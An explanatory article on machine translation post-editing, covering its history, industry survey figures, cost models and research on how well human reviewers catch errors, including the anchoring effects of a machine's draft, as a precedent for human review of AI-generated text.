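# Machine translation post-editing as a precedent for human review of AI-generated output

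## What post-editing is and how it became routine work

In machine translation post-editing, a human translator checks machine-translated text against the original and corrects it. A few large institutions have paid people to do this since the 1970s, and in the past decade it has become a routine part of translators' work. Programmers, lawyers and editors now review AI output in a similar way. Translators have done this kind of checking for longer, and researchers have studied how they do it, so their work offers evidence on how well professionals check a machine's output when checking is their job.

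### One sentence, three texts

The English Wikipedia article on schizophrenia lists disorganized thinking and speech among the symptoms and adds that "the latter may range from loss of train of thought". *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) reports that in March 2012 Google Translate rendered this as "Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée". Most readers would take the French word *train* to mean a railway train. The French idiom is to lose the thread (*le fil*), and a translator in the paper's experiment changed the clause to "Ceux-ci peuvent aller de la perte du fil de la pensée".

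Post-editing differs from ordinary translation in having three texts instead of two. Here they are the English source, Google's French draft and the corrected version.

The translator's two corrections here called for different skills. A French reader would notice that the train is wrong without seeing the English. The change from singular *celui-ci* to plural *ceux-ci* depends on whether "the latter" refers to speech alone or to thinking and speech together. Both versions are correct French, so only someone who reads the English can choose between them, and two good translators might still disagree.

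Translators call a fault in the language of the translation a fluency error, which a reviewer can see without looking at the source. An accuracy error is a place where the translation's meaning differs from the source's. The same English sentence later contains the phrase "in severe cases", referring to incoherence. If a draft translated this as *dans la plupart des cas*, "in most cases", the medical claim would be false, but a reviewer who read only the French would have no reason to question it because the language would be flawless.

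The catch rate is the share of a draft's errors that the reviewer corrects. Residual errors are those left in the text after review, including any the reviewer introduced. Over-editing is making changes that don't improve the text, such as replacing *aller de* with *varier de* in the example. Each such change takes only a few seconds, but over thousands of sentences they waste time and occasionally introduce errors.

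The amount of correction needed depends on what the client wants the text for. ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing, defines two levels (ISO, 2017). Full post-editing aims for a text "comparable to a product obtained by human translation", while light post-editing aims for "a merely comprehensible text". A light post-editor would have to fix the train, because it obscures the meaning, and could leave a clumsy but clear phrase alone. The standard's requirements cover only full post-editing, and an annex gives guidance on light post-editing.

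Revision is a check by a second person of a translation that someone has already made or post-edited. ISO defines it as a bilingual examination of the target text against the source text for suitability to the agreed purpose. It differs from what the standard calls verification, in which a project manager confirms that the job meets its specifications. The manager doesn't need to read the source language to do this.

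Psychology has two terms for what a draft may do to the person checking it. Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on a person's later judgment. A translator who has seen the machine's version may build a sentence differently than they would have from scratch, even while checking every word. Green and colleagues found that machine suggestions primed their translators in this way, though the translators still produced new translations rather than copies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a translator reads past "in most cases" because the previous forty sentences were fine.

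### From a 1952 proposal to language models

The first machine translation researchers hoped to do without translators, but doubts arose early. *Know thine enemy* (Farrell, 2023) describes a 1951 report for UNESCO in which John Edwin Holmström predicted that the output would be "atrocious" and worse than any human translator's. A year later, at the first international conference on machine translation, the linguist Erwin Reifler proposed that one person remove ambiguities from the source text before translation and another correct the output.

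The conference's organiser, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, went further and came to believe that fully automatic high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", because machines lack knowledge of the world. His demonstration, published in 1960, used the sentence "The box was in the pen", where the box is a child's toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, which can't be worked out from the grammar. If Bar-Hillel was right, post-editing would be needed for as long as people used machine translation.

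In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the results of a decade of government funding for machine translation. It reported that when Georgetown University's project tried to produce usable translations in 1962, the project had to resort to post-editing, and the post-edited text took slightly longer to produce and cost more than conventional human translation. American funding shrank, and research stalled. Combining human and machine work was one of the ways the field later restarted.

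Large institutions with steady volumes of similar text were the first to adopt post-editing. The European Commission and the Pan American Health Organization both brought machine translation into routine use around the end of the 1970s, with staff correcting the output. By the 1980s, the Commission's translators distinguished rapid from conventional post-editing, the forerunners of light and full post-editing. Environment Canada used a system called METEO to translate weather forecasts from 1982 to 2001. Forecasts suited machine translation because they have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences, and Farrell notes that some commentators credited METEO with a quality level of 95 percent.

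Even after personal computers had become common, Farrell writes, freelance translators were rarely offered post-editing jobs. The raw output was so poor that correcting it saved little effort, and clients also had to recover the cost of training and maintaining the system. For most of its history, post-editing was therefore mostly confined to a few institutions and, later, some corporations, and it came to employ large numbers of translators much more recently.

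Post-editors also faced different errors with each generation of software. The early systems were rule-based: linguists wrote dictionaries and grammar rules, and the program applied them. When a rule failed on an ambiguous word or a long sentence, the result was often word salad, but the rule failed the same way every time, so post-editors could learn to expect a system's errors. Statistical systems, which dominated research from the 1990s, used large collections of existing translations to calculate which phrases usually corresponded, then joined the likeliest ones together. Each phrase might sound natural, but agreement could be lost between phrases, or an idiom could be translated by its parts. The lost train of thought is a typical example. Farrell says that with both kinds of system, a wrong translation was usually obviously wrong, and even a person who could not read the source might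 spot the problem without knowing how to fix it.

Neural machine translation replaced statistical machine translation from about 2016. A neural network takes in the whole sentence and generates the translation word by word, with each choice depending on the words already written, so the result no longer reads like joined fragments. The remaining errors, such as an omitted clause, a missing negative or a pronoun attached to the wrong person, tend to occur in otherwise good prose. Farrell describes grammatical sentences with no apparent fault "except for the fact that they sometimes do not actually mean" what the original means. By 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system matched human translators on Chinese news, but others disputed this.

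Large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have been another option since late 2022. They can translate, follow instructions about tone and terminology, and post-edit another system's draft. They can also produce plausible falsehoods, which would look like the rest of the translation. Reviewers have had less and less to correct since the 1990s, but a growing share of the errors can be found only by reading the source text.

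Translation training and standards bodies are revising their requirements. The European Master's in Translation, a network of university programmes, rewrote its list of required skills this year, and *Competence Framework 2026* (Kocijančič Pokorn, Salmi and colleagues, 2026) gives large language models and neural translation as the reason. ISO 18587 is also under revision. Crossley, writing from inside the British trade association's standards committee, reports in *ISO 18587* that the new version keeps the distinction between light and full post-editing, lets the customer's specifications determine which applies, and adds a clause and an annex to help project managers judge whether a text is suitable for post-editing. The draft that DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened for comment until 11 November replaces "machine translation output" in the title with "non-human translation output",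 which is broad enough to include language models. The 2017 edition, published when neural systems had been in commercial use for barely a year, states in its introduction that no system's output equals human translation and that quality therefore depends on the post-editor's competence.

### How much of the work it is now

In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), language companies reported using machine translation in 50 percent of their projects, and freelancers in 54 percent of theirs. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* reports that the same survey's figure rose from just over 30 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024. Companies also reported using generative AI in 34 percent of projects.

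Not every translator who uses machine translation post-edits it, though. Some may glance at the machine's version for an idea, or use it as a sort of dictionary, and then write something else. Farrell surveyed professional translators and found that nearly 70 percent used machine translation in some way, but fewer than one in five of those post-edited when they could choose their method. Just over half of all the translators surveyed sometimes or often accepted post-editing jobs from clients.

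According to ELIS Research, 24 percent of freelancers' projects arrive with the client's machine translation already in place, the same share as the year before. Overall use grew because more translators chose to use the software themselves. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a British survey in which post-editing made up a similar share, 23.5 percent, of the average translator's work. Almost two-thirds of respondents put it below a quarter, and close to a fifth put it above half. The survey covered 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) in August and September 2024, according to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026). In a French professional association's 2022 survey, 57 percent of translators refused post-editing outright because they found it dull or badly paid, while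 for those who accepted it, it made up about a fifth of their business.

Roughly a quarter of a working translator's output in these countries is strictly post-editing, and perhaps half involves a machine at some stage. Both figures are uncertain because the surveys rely on self-reports, and ELIS Research warns that its answers partly reflect the mood of the market. Its sample also leans heavily towards freelancers and small firms, with 88 percent of participating companies reporting revenue under five million euros. The share also varies widely among public bodies. Post-editing made up 16 percent of outsourced work on average among the language departments in the survey, but only 2 percent at national agencies.

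The share is probably still growing. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed certified translators in Quebec at the end of 2025, and more agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing. Most worked from English into French, a language pair that machine translation handles well. Nearly half had more than twenty years' experience, long enough to have worked without it.

### Older cases of people checking machines

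Post-editing is probably the longest-running large case of professionals checking prose produced by a machine. Professionals have checked other kinds of machine output for as long or longer. Airline pilots have supervised autopilots since the 1930s, and factory inspectors were examining machine-made parts well before that. Physicians have corrected computer-written readings of electrocardiograms since the 1970s, about as long as the Commission's staff have corrected machine translations.

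A sentence has many acceptable translations, so a post-editor has no fixed standard to check a draft against. They must work out what the source means and then judge whether the draft conveys it. A pilot monitoring an autopilot, by contrast, watches the instruments for departures from a heading and altitude that the crew has set, and an inspector compares a part with a drawing or a gauge. Reviewing a memo or summary written by an AI system is much closer to post-editing than to monitoring an autopilot.

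Like pilots and cardiologists, post-editors could do the whole job alone, whereas a factory inspector usually could not have made the part. Researchers can therefore compare a reviewer's work with the same person's unaided work. Green and colleagues had each translator do some of 27 sentences from scratch and the rest with a draft that they could accept, change or delete. The unaided translations were needed to tell whether the draft had helped.

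Monolingual post-editing is a long-running attempt to do without bilingual reviewers. A native speaker of the target language, perhaps an expert in the subject, corrects the draft without being able to read the source. Two studies from the era of statistical machine translation, summarised by Green and colleagues, found that these post-editors improved the machine's output but could not match bilingual translators and were typically slower. Farrell thinks neural systems have made the approach unworkable, because the errors that remain give someone reading only the translation no reliable sign that anything is wrong.

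## Deciding what to review and how thoroughly

Anyone who needs a translation can publish the machine's draft unedited, pay someone to post-edit it, or pay for a human translation. *The machine translator's visibility* (Moorkens, 2025) describes the industry's rule of thumb for choosing, which is that machines should do less of the work when a text will be used for longer, is worth more, or could do more harm if it contains a mistake. Some companies run three separate pipelines on this basis. For example, a hotel guest's review might be published unedited, a software help page might go to a post-editor, and a contract or medicine leaflet would go to a translator who starts from the source text.

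An error in a printed manual can mislead people for ten years, so a manual needs more thorough review than a chat message that one person will read. The decision also depends on the readers, because those who don't know the source language can't check the translation. Moorkens therefore favours clear labels on raw machine output wherever a mistake could do harm.

The rule doesn't account for how bad the draft is or how well the reviewer will correct it. Both become part of the decision once a company writes down what each choice costs.

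### The three costs

Suppose a draft contains e errors and each published error causes an average loss of L, through complaints, reprints, lost customers or injuries. Publishing the draft without review then causes a loss of eL.

A reviewer charges R, corrects a share d of the errors (the catch rate) and introduces i new ones. The published text then has e(1 − d) old errors and i new ones, so the total cost of review is R + (e(1 − d) + i)L.

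A translator working by hand charges H and makes h errors, for a total of H + hL.

Reviewing a draft costs less than publishing it unreviewed when (ed − i)L > R, where ed is the number of errors the reviewer removes, i is the number the reviewer adds, L is the loss per error, and R is the reviewer's fee. Doing the work by hand costs less than review when the extra fee, H − R, is smaller than the loss from the extra errors a reviewed draft would contain.

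Suppose a draft translation has 12 errors. A reviewer charges £60, corrects nine of them and introduces one, leaving four. A translator working from scratch charges £100 and makes two errors.

| Loss per error (L) | Publish the draft | Review it | Translate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | **£60** | £80 | £110 |
| £10 | £120 | **£100** | £120 |
| £50 | £600 | £260 | **£200** |

With these figures, the translators' rule of thumb means that publishing without review is cheapest when an error costs less than £7.50, review is cheapest when it costs between £7.50 and £20, and above £20 the company should pay for a translation by hand.

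The range of losses for which review is the best choice depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer corrects 90 percent, review is best for losses between about £6 and £200 an error. If the reviewer corrects only half, review is never best, because publishing without review is cheapest up to £10 an error and doing the work by hand is cheapest beyond that.

The same arithmetic applies to thoroughness. If an extra £27 of checking time raised the catch rate from 75 to 90 percent, it would remove 1.8 more errors, and would be worthwhile if each error cost more than £15. Over-editing raises R, and sometimes i, without raising d.

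Using a single L is a simplification, since a clumsy phrase does far less harm than a wrong dose. Light post-editing makes sense when a few kinds of error cause most of the loss and a reviewer can find them in a quick read. But if reviewers mostly fix clumsy phrases and miss wrong doses, a catch rate that counts all errors equally will make the review look better than it is.

### Sorting by automatic score

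Nobody knows e until someone has checked the draft. Quality estimation software estimates it by comparing the source with the draft and predicting a score. A manager sets a threshold, and drafts that score above it skip human review or get a lighter one. Moorkens notes that some organisations already use such software to assign texts to pipelines.

A score of this kind estimates how good the translation is, but not how much harm an error would do. A medical leaflet with one wrong number in two thousand words can deserve a high score and still need a reviewer. The score can also be wrong. If a good draft scores too low, the company pays for an unnecessary review, but if a bad draft scores too high, nobody reviews it and none of its errors are caught.

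In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) tested a related tool at Google. They compared 11 ways of producing a translation, including one in which software located likely errors and a language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, corrected them. The tool wasn't built for sorting, but it also had to detect whether a passage needed work. Expert raters marked the errors in every version, and software converted their marks into penalty points.

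On 1,175 Chinese passages that a leading system had translated into English, the tool changed 11 percent of the drafts and human post-editors changed 71 percent. The raters had found errors in well over half the drafts, so the tool must have left most of the flawed ones, more than 500, unchanged. The human editors must have changed at least a hundred drafts in which the raters had found no errors. Yet the tool made the corrections that mattered most, lowering the average penalty from 2.22 to 1.94, nearly as low as the human editors' 1.87.

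The same tool changed 61 percent of the English-to-German drafts, and the penalty rose slightly, from 3.30 to 3.36, while human editors brought it down to 2.98. A manager could not have predicted this from the Chinese results alone. Before relying on an automatic score, a company needs to have people check a sample of the drafts that passed, separately for each language pair and type of text.

Newer models do better, and automatic correction is becoming a fourth choice beside the original three. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) reports that language models given simple instructions can match human post-editors, although showing them the whole document did not consistently improve their results. An automatic corrector has its own catch rate and introduces its own errors, but it costs almost nothing. A human reviewing its output would find fewer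 errors for the same fee.

Liu and colleagues' figures show that the benefit of human review falls quickly as drafts improve. In English to German, post-editors removed 41 percent of the penalty from a middling system's drafts but only 10 percent from the best system's. The fee doesn't fall in proportion, because the reviewer still has to read everything. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) found no straightforward relation between the quality of the machine's output and the effort needed to edit it.

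### How much time review saves

Most research on post-editing has compared R with H, usually in hours. Hans Krings ran some of the earliest experiments in 1989 and 1990. According to Green and colleagues, his participants took 7 percent less time to post-edit than to translate on paper, but 20 percent more on a computer screen. Krings also had them say their thoughts aloud, which slowed them by nearly a third. Post-editing the output of that period saved little time at best.

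Twenty years later, the software company Autodesk wanted to know how much machine translation would save on its manuals and menus. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Plitt and Masselot (2010) trained a statistical system on the company's past translations and drew a random sample of the following year's new text. Twelve translators working into French, Italian, German and Spanish first translated some of the sample by hand to set individual baselines, then post-edited the rest. Software timed every sentence.

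In this test, post-editing raised throughput, the number of words translated per hour, by 74 percent. Plitt and Masselot calculate in a footnote that this saves 43 percent of the time (1 − 1/1.74). Green and colleagues mistakenly cite the test as showing a 74 percent average reduction in time. A job that takes ten hours by hand would take about 5.7 hours with post-editing according to the correct figure, but 2.6 according to the misquoted one. A company that budgeted for 2.6 hours would either lose money or press its reviewers to work at more than twice the speed that Autodesk measured.

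When post-editing, translators spent 70 percent less time typing than when translating by hand, and 31 percent less time pausing, which includes reading, thinking and looking things up. Autodesk's quality reviewers, who didn't know which texts had been post-edited, flagged more sentences for correction in the translations done by hand, though they considered all the translations publishable. The conditions somewhat favoured post-editing, because the system covered Autodesk's vocabulary and everyone post-edited second, when the material was more familiar. Plitt and Masselot also discarded the 1.6 percent of sentences that took longer than five minutes, which made up 22 percent of the recorded time.

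Results at other companies were more mixed. Green and colleagues report that Adobe found time savings of 22 to 51 percent in a small test, while at the Latvian firm Tilde all the translators made more errors when they post-edited.

Green and colleagues designed a more tightly controlled experiment to settle the question. They hired 48 translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German, and randomly assigned sentences to post-editing or unaided translation. If a translator stopped typing for three minutes, the program submitted the text as it stood. Crowd workers then compared the translations in pairs, using a reference translation, and picked the better one.

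Post-editing was faster in all three languages, and the crowd workers also ranked the post-edited sentences higher, though less decisively in German. The analysis allowed for some people and some sentences benefiting more than others, which earlier studies had mostly ignored. The quality result is weaker than the time result. The crowd workers weren't professional translators, and the translators saw one sentence at a time and couldn't return to it, so the experiment couldn't test consistency across a document.

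The largest set of figures comes from the ordinary work of a translation company, TranslateMedia. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed its records from January 2019 to June 2021, which covered 90 million words, 879 linguists and 11 language pairs. Neural machine translation supplied the drafts for post-editing. Post-editors averaged 66 percent more words per hour than translators working by hand, so the same text took about 40 percent less time. Second linguists also checked post-edited texts 38 percent faster than hand-translated ones. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better or easier, or that the checkers may have taken less care with them, but the records can't show which.

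### Results with language models

The savings reported with language models are of a similar size. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 language models or none. They translated short texts, which took ten minutes each by hand, from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Those with a model took 31 percent less time. Their grades were slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators took 12 percent less time and earned better grades.

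In *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, 27 professionals translated official documents from English into Spanish. They were significantly faster when post-editing, and the overall quality was about the same. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had four literary translators translate passages of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian. They spent 64 minutes in total on drafts from GPT-4, 116 minutes translating by hand, and 120 minutes on drafts from the older GPT-3.5. Four people are too few to establish the size of the gain, but the result shows that post-editing can save nearly half the time with one model's drafts and none with its predecessor's.

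Liu and colleagues most directly challenge the rule that the most important texts should go to a human translator. In both of their language pairs, post-edited drafts from the best system had significantly fewer penalty points than new translations they commissioned from professionals. They assumed that post-editing costs 60 percent as much as translation, which agrees with the Autodesk and TranslateMedia figures. If review is both cheaper and more accurate, work by hand is never the best choice, however large L becomes.

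That conclusion depends on who translates by hand. Liu and colleagues also had an older set of professional translations of the same texts. The older translations from Chinese had 5.63 penalty points per passage, against 2.05 for the new ones. In German, the older set did slightly better than the post-edited drafts. A company that sends its contracts to a human translator for safety relies on that translator's error rate, which it has probably never measured.

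### Why averages mislead

At Autodesk, translators' gains in speed ranged from 20 to 131 percent, and the slower translators gained most. Merali similarly found that a tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time taken by 21 percent for the slower half of translators and 5 percent for the faster half. A company whose translators are already fast should therefore expect a smaller gain than the published average.

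The effect of post-editing varies as much between languages and texts as it does between people. At TranslateMedia, post-editing raised average speed by 130 percent from English into French but lowered it by 7 percent from English into Swedish, even though linguists had post-edited more than a million words of Swedish. In *DivEMT* (2022), 18 professionals translated the same English documents into six languages. Post-editing was consistently faster, but the gains varied widely with the language and the system. Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I*, concludes from earlier research that both speed and quality seem to depend on the subject of the text. *QE4PE* (2025) found that the effect of highlighting likely errors on editing speed also depends on language and subject.

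A few extreme jobs can also make an average unrepresentative of the rest. At TranslateMedia, post-editing from English into Polish looked 18 percent faster than translating by hand. But one post-editing job was recorded at 9,721 words an hour, a speed at which a linguist could barely read the two texts, let alone edit the translation. When Terribile excluded the outliers, which made up 11 percent of the post-editing jobs, the rest averaged 520 words an hour, compared with 544 by hand.

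Terribile averages speeds across jobs, so the results can't be converted exactly into hours saved. For example, if one 1,000-word job goes at 500 words an hour and another at 2,000, the average speed is 1,250, but the two jobs together take two and a half hours, which is 800 words an hour. The texts being compared also differ, because the company's managers chose which ones to post-edit, partly by how well they expected the machine to translate them.

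Counting the changes or asking the translators also fails to give a good estimate of R. The Autodesk post-editor who changed the most was also the fastest. Castaldo and colleagues' translators spent the longest on the GPT-3.5 drafts that needed the fewest edits, and in Terribile's data the amount of editing was only moderately related to speed. *Human-centered, augmented machine translation* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025) describes early trials of a program that suggested the next words as translators typed. The translators felt faster with it, but their output fell by as much as 35 percent.

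A company that wants to use the cost formulas has to measure its own people on its own texts, as Autodesk did, with a random sample and a baseline for each translator. Timing the work gives R and H. To find the catch rate, the company must also know which errors were in the draft before review.

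## Judging the source independently of the machine's draft

A reviewer can correct a mistranslation only after noticing that the source means something different. Someone translating from scratch has to work out what the source means before writing anything, but a post-editor starts with a sentence that already contains a choice of words, a structure and an interpretation of the source.

Green and colleagues logged translators' keyboard and mouse activity during unaided translation and post-editing. When working unaided, translators paused to read, then typed, then reviewed their translation. When they post-edited, these stages ran together. They paused less often but for longer, and pauses took up more of the total time. The logs can't show whether a translator spent a long pause working out the English source or just reading the draft.

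### Reusing a draft and inheriting its mistakes

The city of Rhodes has a web page about its Palace of the Grand Master. The Greek text places the palace at the lower acropolis of the ancient city, but the English translation puts it "below the acropolis". In *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, Litwin (2025) examined 94 Polish translations that students made from the English page.

In one sentence, the English gives the position of a ruined church before mentioning the church. Seventy percent of the students kept that order, which Litwin thinks suits a visitor walking round the site. The students had more trouble with the location of the palace. Their versions left it out or blurred it, although the Greek page was on the same website and they could have settled the question with a free translation program.

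The students were translating the English, not correcting a machine's draft, and nobody translated the Greek directly for comparison. Translators also often have good reasons to keep a sentence's order, so the 70 percent does not measure anchoring.

Keeping a draft's words or sentence order does no harm if the reviewer has understood the source and finds them acceptable, and changing them would be over-editing. Anchoring on a misreading is harmful because the reviewer's other corrections then build on it. A reviewer who believes that the palace is below the acropolis might fix the grammar and choose a better verb, but the sentence would still send tourists to the wrong place. Anchoring can also affect what people think, as when AI writing aids shift their users' opinions.

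### How close final texts stay to the draft

To test whether machine drafts prime translators, Green and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn Google's version of each sentence into the translators' post-edited and unaided versions. Any two translations of a sentence are likely to share some words, so the unaided versions showed how much resemblance to expect without priming. The post-edited versions were closer to Google's in all three languages, and the difference was far larger than chance could explain.

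Translation edit rate (TER), a common measure of this kind, is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another, divided by the number of words in the second text. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word, or moves a run of words. In the French clause about the lost train of thought, the translator replaced four words (*Celui-ci*, *peut*, *d'un* and *train*) and the corrected clause has 11, so the TER is 4/11, or 0.36. If the reviewer changes nothing, the TER is 0.

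*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) calculated translation edit rate (TER) for 24,220 pieces of English text that Amazon had translated into Hindi. Post-editors had corrected drafts from an older neural system. The researchers had a newer language model, GPT-OSS 120B, translate the same texts, then compared both machine versions with the post-edited text. The post-edited text was closer to the old draft in 55.3 percent of cases, closer to the newer model's version in 23.7 percent, and equally close to both in 21 percent. The average TER was 0.43 for the old drafts and 0.52 for the newer model's output. So the post-editors made about 43 edits per hundred words, and their text still tended to be closer to the draft they had seen.

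Dhaipule and colleagues reason that the two distances would be similar if the post-editors had worked independently of the draft. That is true only if both systems' output is equally close to what translators write unaided, and the researchers had no translations made from scratch to check this. Green and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of priming because it included such translations. The Amazon researchers also selected texts in which post-editors had made the language less formal or tidied the punctuation, so the percentages may not apply to the rest of the company's post-editing.

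A text that stays close to its draft isn't necessarily worse. A good draft needs few changes, and reviewers in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment made the fewest changes to texts that started as human translations. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), five evaluators each compared 47 pairs of post-edited and unaided translations. They preferred the post-edited text 79 times, the unaided one 58 times, and neither 98 times. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that starting from a draft lowered quality.

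An editor who stays close to a poor draft can leave its errors in place. In *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013) asked eight volunteers from a software support forum to correct drafts from a statistical system. Those who changed the most generally improved the text the most.

Staying close to the machine's draft can also harm a translation in ways that error counts don't measure. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, found that post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary and kept more features of the source language than translations made from scratch.

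A company that grades new translation models by their closeness to old post-edits can even choose the wrong one. Dhaipule and colleagues trained one model to imitate the old post-edits and another to correct their weaknesses. The first came closest to the post-edited texts, but the share of its translations that passed every quality check rose by only 1.8 percentage points. The second moved further from the post-edited texts, and its share rose by 14.9 points, although it made more accuracy errors than before.

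### When following the draft helps

In Green and colleagues' study, the machine's drafts influenced the translators, and the post-edited translations were also better on average. One could therefore argue that anchoring on a good draft is an advantage, since a translator who would have misread a sentence may get it right because the machine did.

Suppose a text has 100 sentences that are easy to misread. A translator working alone would misread ten of them, and the machine misreads five, including one that the translator would also misread. That leaves nine sentences that only the translator would misread and four that only the machine misreads. If the translator always adopts the machine's interpretation, errors fall from ten to five.

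Now suppose the text is on a subject the machine handles badly. The translator would make five errors working alone and ten when following the draft.

Suppose a translator working alone would get the meaning of *t* sentences wrong that the machine gets right, and the machine gets *m* sentences wrong that the translator would get right. If the translator follows the draft in a share *a* of each group, the number of errors changes by *a*(*m* − *t*). Anchoring on the draft therefore reduces errors when *m* is smaller than *t*, that is, when the machine makes fewer errors of meaning than the translator on this kind of text.

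This supports giving translators a good draft, but not paying for a review that merely follows it. In the first text, publishing the draft without review would also leave five errors. A reviewer who always accepts the machine's interpretation catches no misreadings, so the client has paid only for better style. To improve on the draft's accuracy, the reviewer has to notice the 13 sentences they would have interpreted differently, then check the source to decide which interpretation is right. If they decide correctly in 11 of the 13, three errors remain, including the one that both the reviewer and the machine made.

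| Errors left in 100 sentences | Translator alone | Draft unreviewed | Reviewer always follows the draft | Reviewer settles 11 of 13 differences correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine understands the text better | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Translator understands the text better | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Halving the number of errors can still raise their total cost. If the machine's four errors in the first text are wrong doses that cost £500 each, and the translator's nine would have been small slips that cost £10 each, following the draft raises the loss from £90 to £2,000. A second reviewer may also miss these errors, since a European Commission study found some that persisted through two checks.

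### Correcting without the source

A reviewer who can't see or read the source has no interpretation of their own to compare with the machine's. Koponen and Salmi (2015), in *On the correctness of machine translation*, studied how much of the source's meaning such a reviewer can recover. They gave 48 translation students Finnish machine translations of two English newspaper articles and asked them to correct the text without seeing the English.

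Half of the sentences the students edited had the right meaning afterward, but many of those had been right before. Counting each student's version separately, the students edited 763 sentences with the wrong meaning and corrected the meaning in 303 of them, or 40 percent. They also edited 273 sentences whose meaning was already right, and made 60 of them wrong.

One of the articles contained the phrase "a decade and a half", which one system translated as "quite a decade". Nine of the 11 students with this version edited the sentence, for example by deleting "quite a", but none guessed that the period was fifteen years. Elsewhere, "people are given unlimited cheap or free calls" became "people are called", which fitted so well into the sentence that nobody changed it.

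The articles came from Finnish school-leaving exams in English, so many of the students could probably have corrected both phrases if they had seen the original. Koponen and Salmi had no comparison group to test this. Mitchell and colleagues compared editing with and without the source, with mixed results. In German, the volunteers brought 56 percent of segments closer to the source's meaning when they could see the English, and 43 percent when they couldn't. In French, the figures were 64 and 67 percent. In both languages, they damaged the meaning of more segments without the source (28 percent against 20 in German, and 15 against 11 in French). The study had only four volunteers per language, some with modest English, and they worked on different texts in the two conditions.

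Studies of revision, where the text to check is a human translation, more clearly favour using the source. *Translation Revision* (Ipsen and Dam, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment by Brunette and colleagues in which the same people revised translations with and without the source. They made more good corrections with it, and Brunette's team called revision without it "an irrational practice, even less helpful than no revision". Isabelle Robert had 16 professional revisers check four comparable texts, each by a different procedure. Reading only the translation gave the worst results and wasn't significantly faster than comparing it with the source once, even though, as *Empirical studies of revision* points out, comparison doubles the amount of text to read.

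The main opposing evidence comes from Picinini and Castilho's *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025). Four professional translators marked errors in Brazilian Portuguese machine translations, first without the English source and a week later with it. On average, they marked a similar number of errors both times. Picinini and Castilho then went through all 333 errors and judged that a reader could detect 325 of them, or 98 percent, from the Portuguese alone.

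The translators only had to mark errors, which is easier than correcting them. A Finnish reader can see that "quite a decade" is odd without knowing what should replace it. Six of the eight errors that Picinini and Castilho considered undetectable were major. In one, a "steep" mountain ridge became "incredible". In another, the machine dropped a sentence telling eBay customers that they need an account to bid in an auction. Someone checking only the Portuguese could correct everything that looked wrong and still publish the instructions without that requirement.

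### Which text to read first

Many guides to revision recommend reading the translation before the source, so that the reviser sees it as its readers will, before the source's wording can make an awkward phrase seem natural. Ipsen and Dam's experiment supports this advice. They gave nine students and recent graduates a Danish translation of a Spanish mobile phone advertisement containing 45 errors. Those who found the most errors had all started from the translation, while those who started from the source found the fewest.

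The participants chose their own order, so the better revisers may simply have preferred to start with the translation. The errors also ranged from mistranslations to faults of style and spelling, many of which are visible without the source, so a high score on this test doesn't show that someone is good at finding mistranslations.

Reading the source first lets the reviewer form an interpretation before seeing the machine's. Riondel (2022), in *Source First or Target First?*, interviewed 22 translators in Switzerland about how they revise colleagues' work. Ten read the source first, nine read the translation first, and three varied. All ten who started with the source said it helped them spot differences in meaning. One translator who had tried both said she questioned the translation less when she read it first. When she read the source first, she compared the translation with the one in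 her head and tended to change more.

In the most direct test for post-editing, which Riondel also reports, Volkart and colleagues showed translation students either the source or the draft first. The order did not significantly affect how long they took or how many errors they corrected, but students who saw the source first made more optional changes. Reading the source first may encourage over-editing, and nobody has yet shown that it helps post-editors catch more errors. In a survey that Riondel cites, 55 percent of respondents said they usually post-edited sentence by sentence starting from the source, and 34 percent starting from the draft.

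Another option is to show the reviewer several drafts, so that no single one seems to be the obvious answer. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, analysed a project in which two post-editors translated about 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia into French. For each sentence, they saw nine machine drafts, each with the system's name and an automatic quality score. They borrowed phrases from several drafts and often disregarded the scores. On average, the scores ranked the drafts from the language model DeepSeek-R1 only fifth, yet the final texts were much closer to those drafts than to any others, with a translation edit rate (TER) of 0.12 against 0.26 for the next system.

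Marmonier and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores didn't anchor the post-editors. The DeepSeek drafts may have anchored them instead, because a final text naturally resembles the draft it started from. The project had no group that worked from one draft or none, so it's unclear whether having nine drafts improved the translators' judgment.

Reading nine drafts also takes time, and the drafts aren't independent, because four of them came from a single language model with different instructions. Reviewers know to look at the source more carefully when the drafts disagree about a sentence, but a misreading that appears in all nine is more convincing because they agree.

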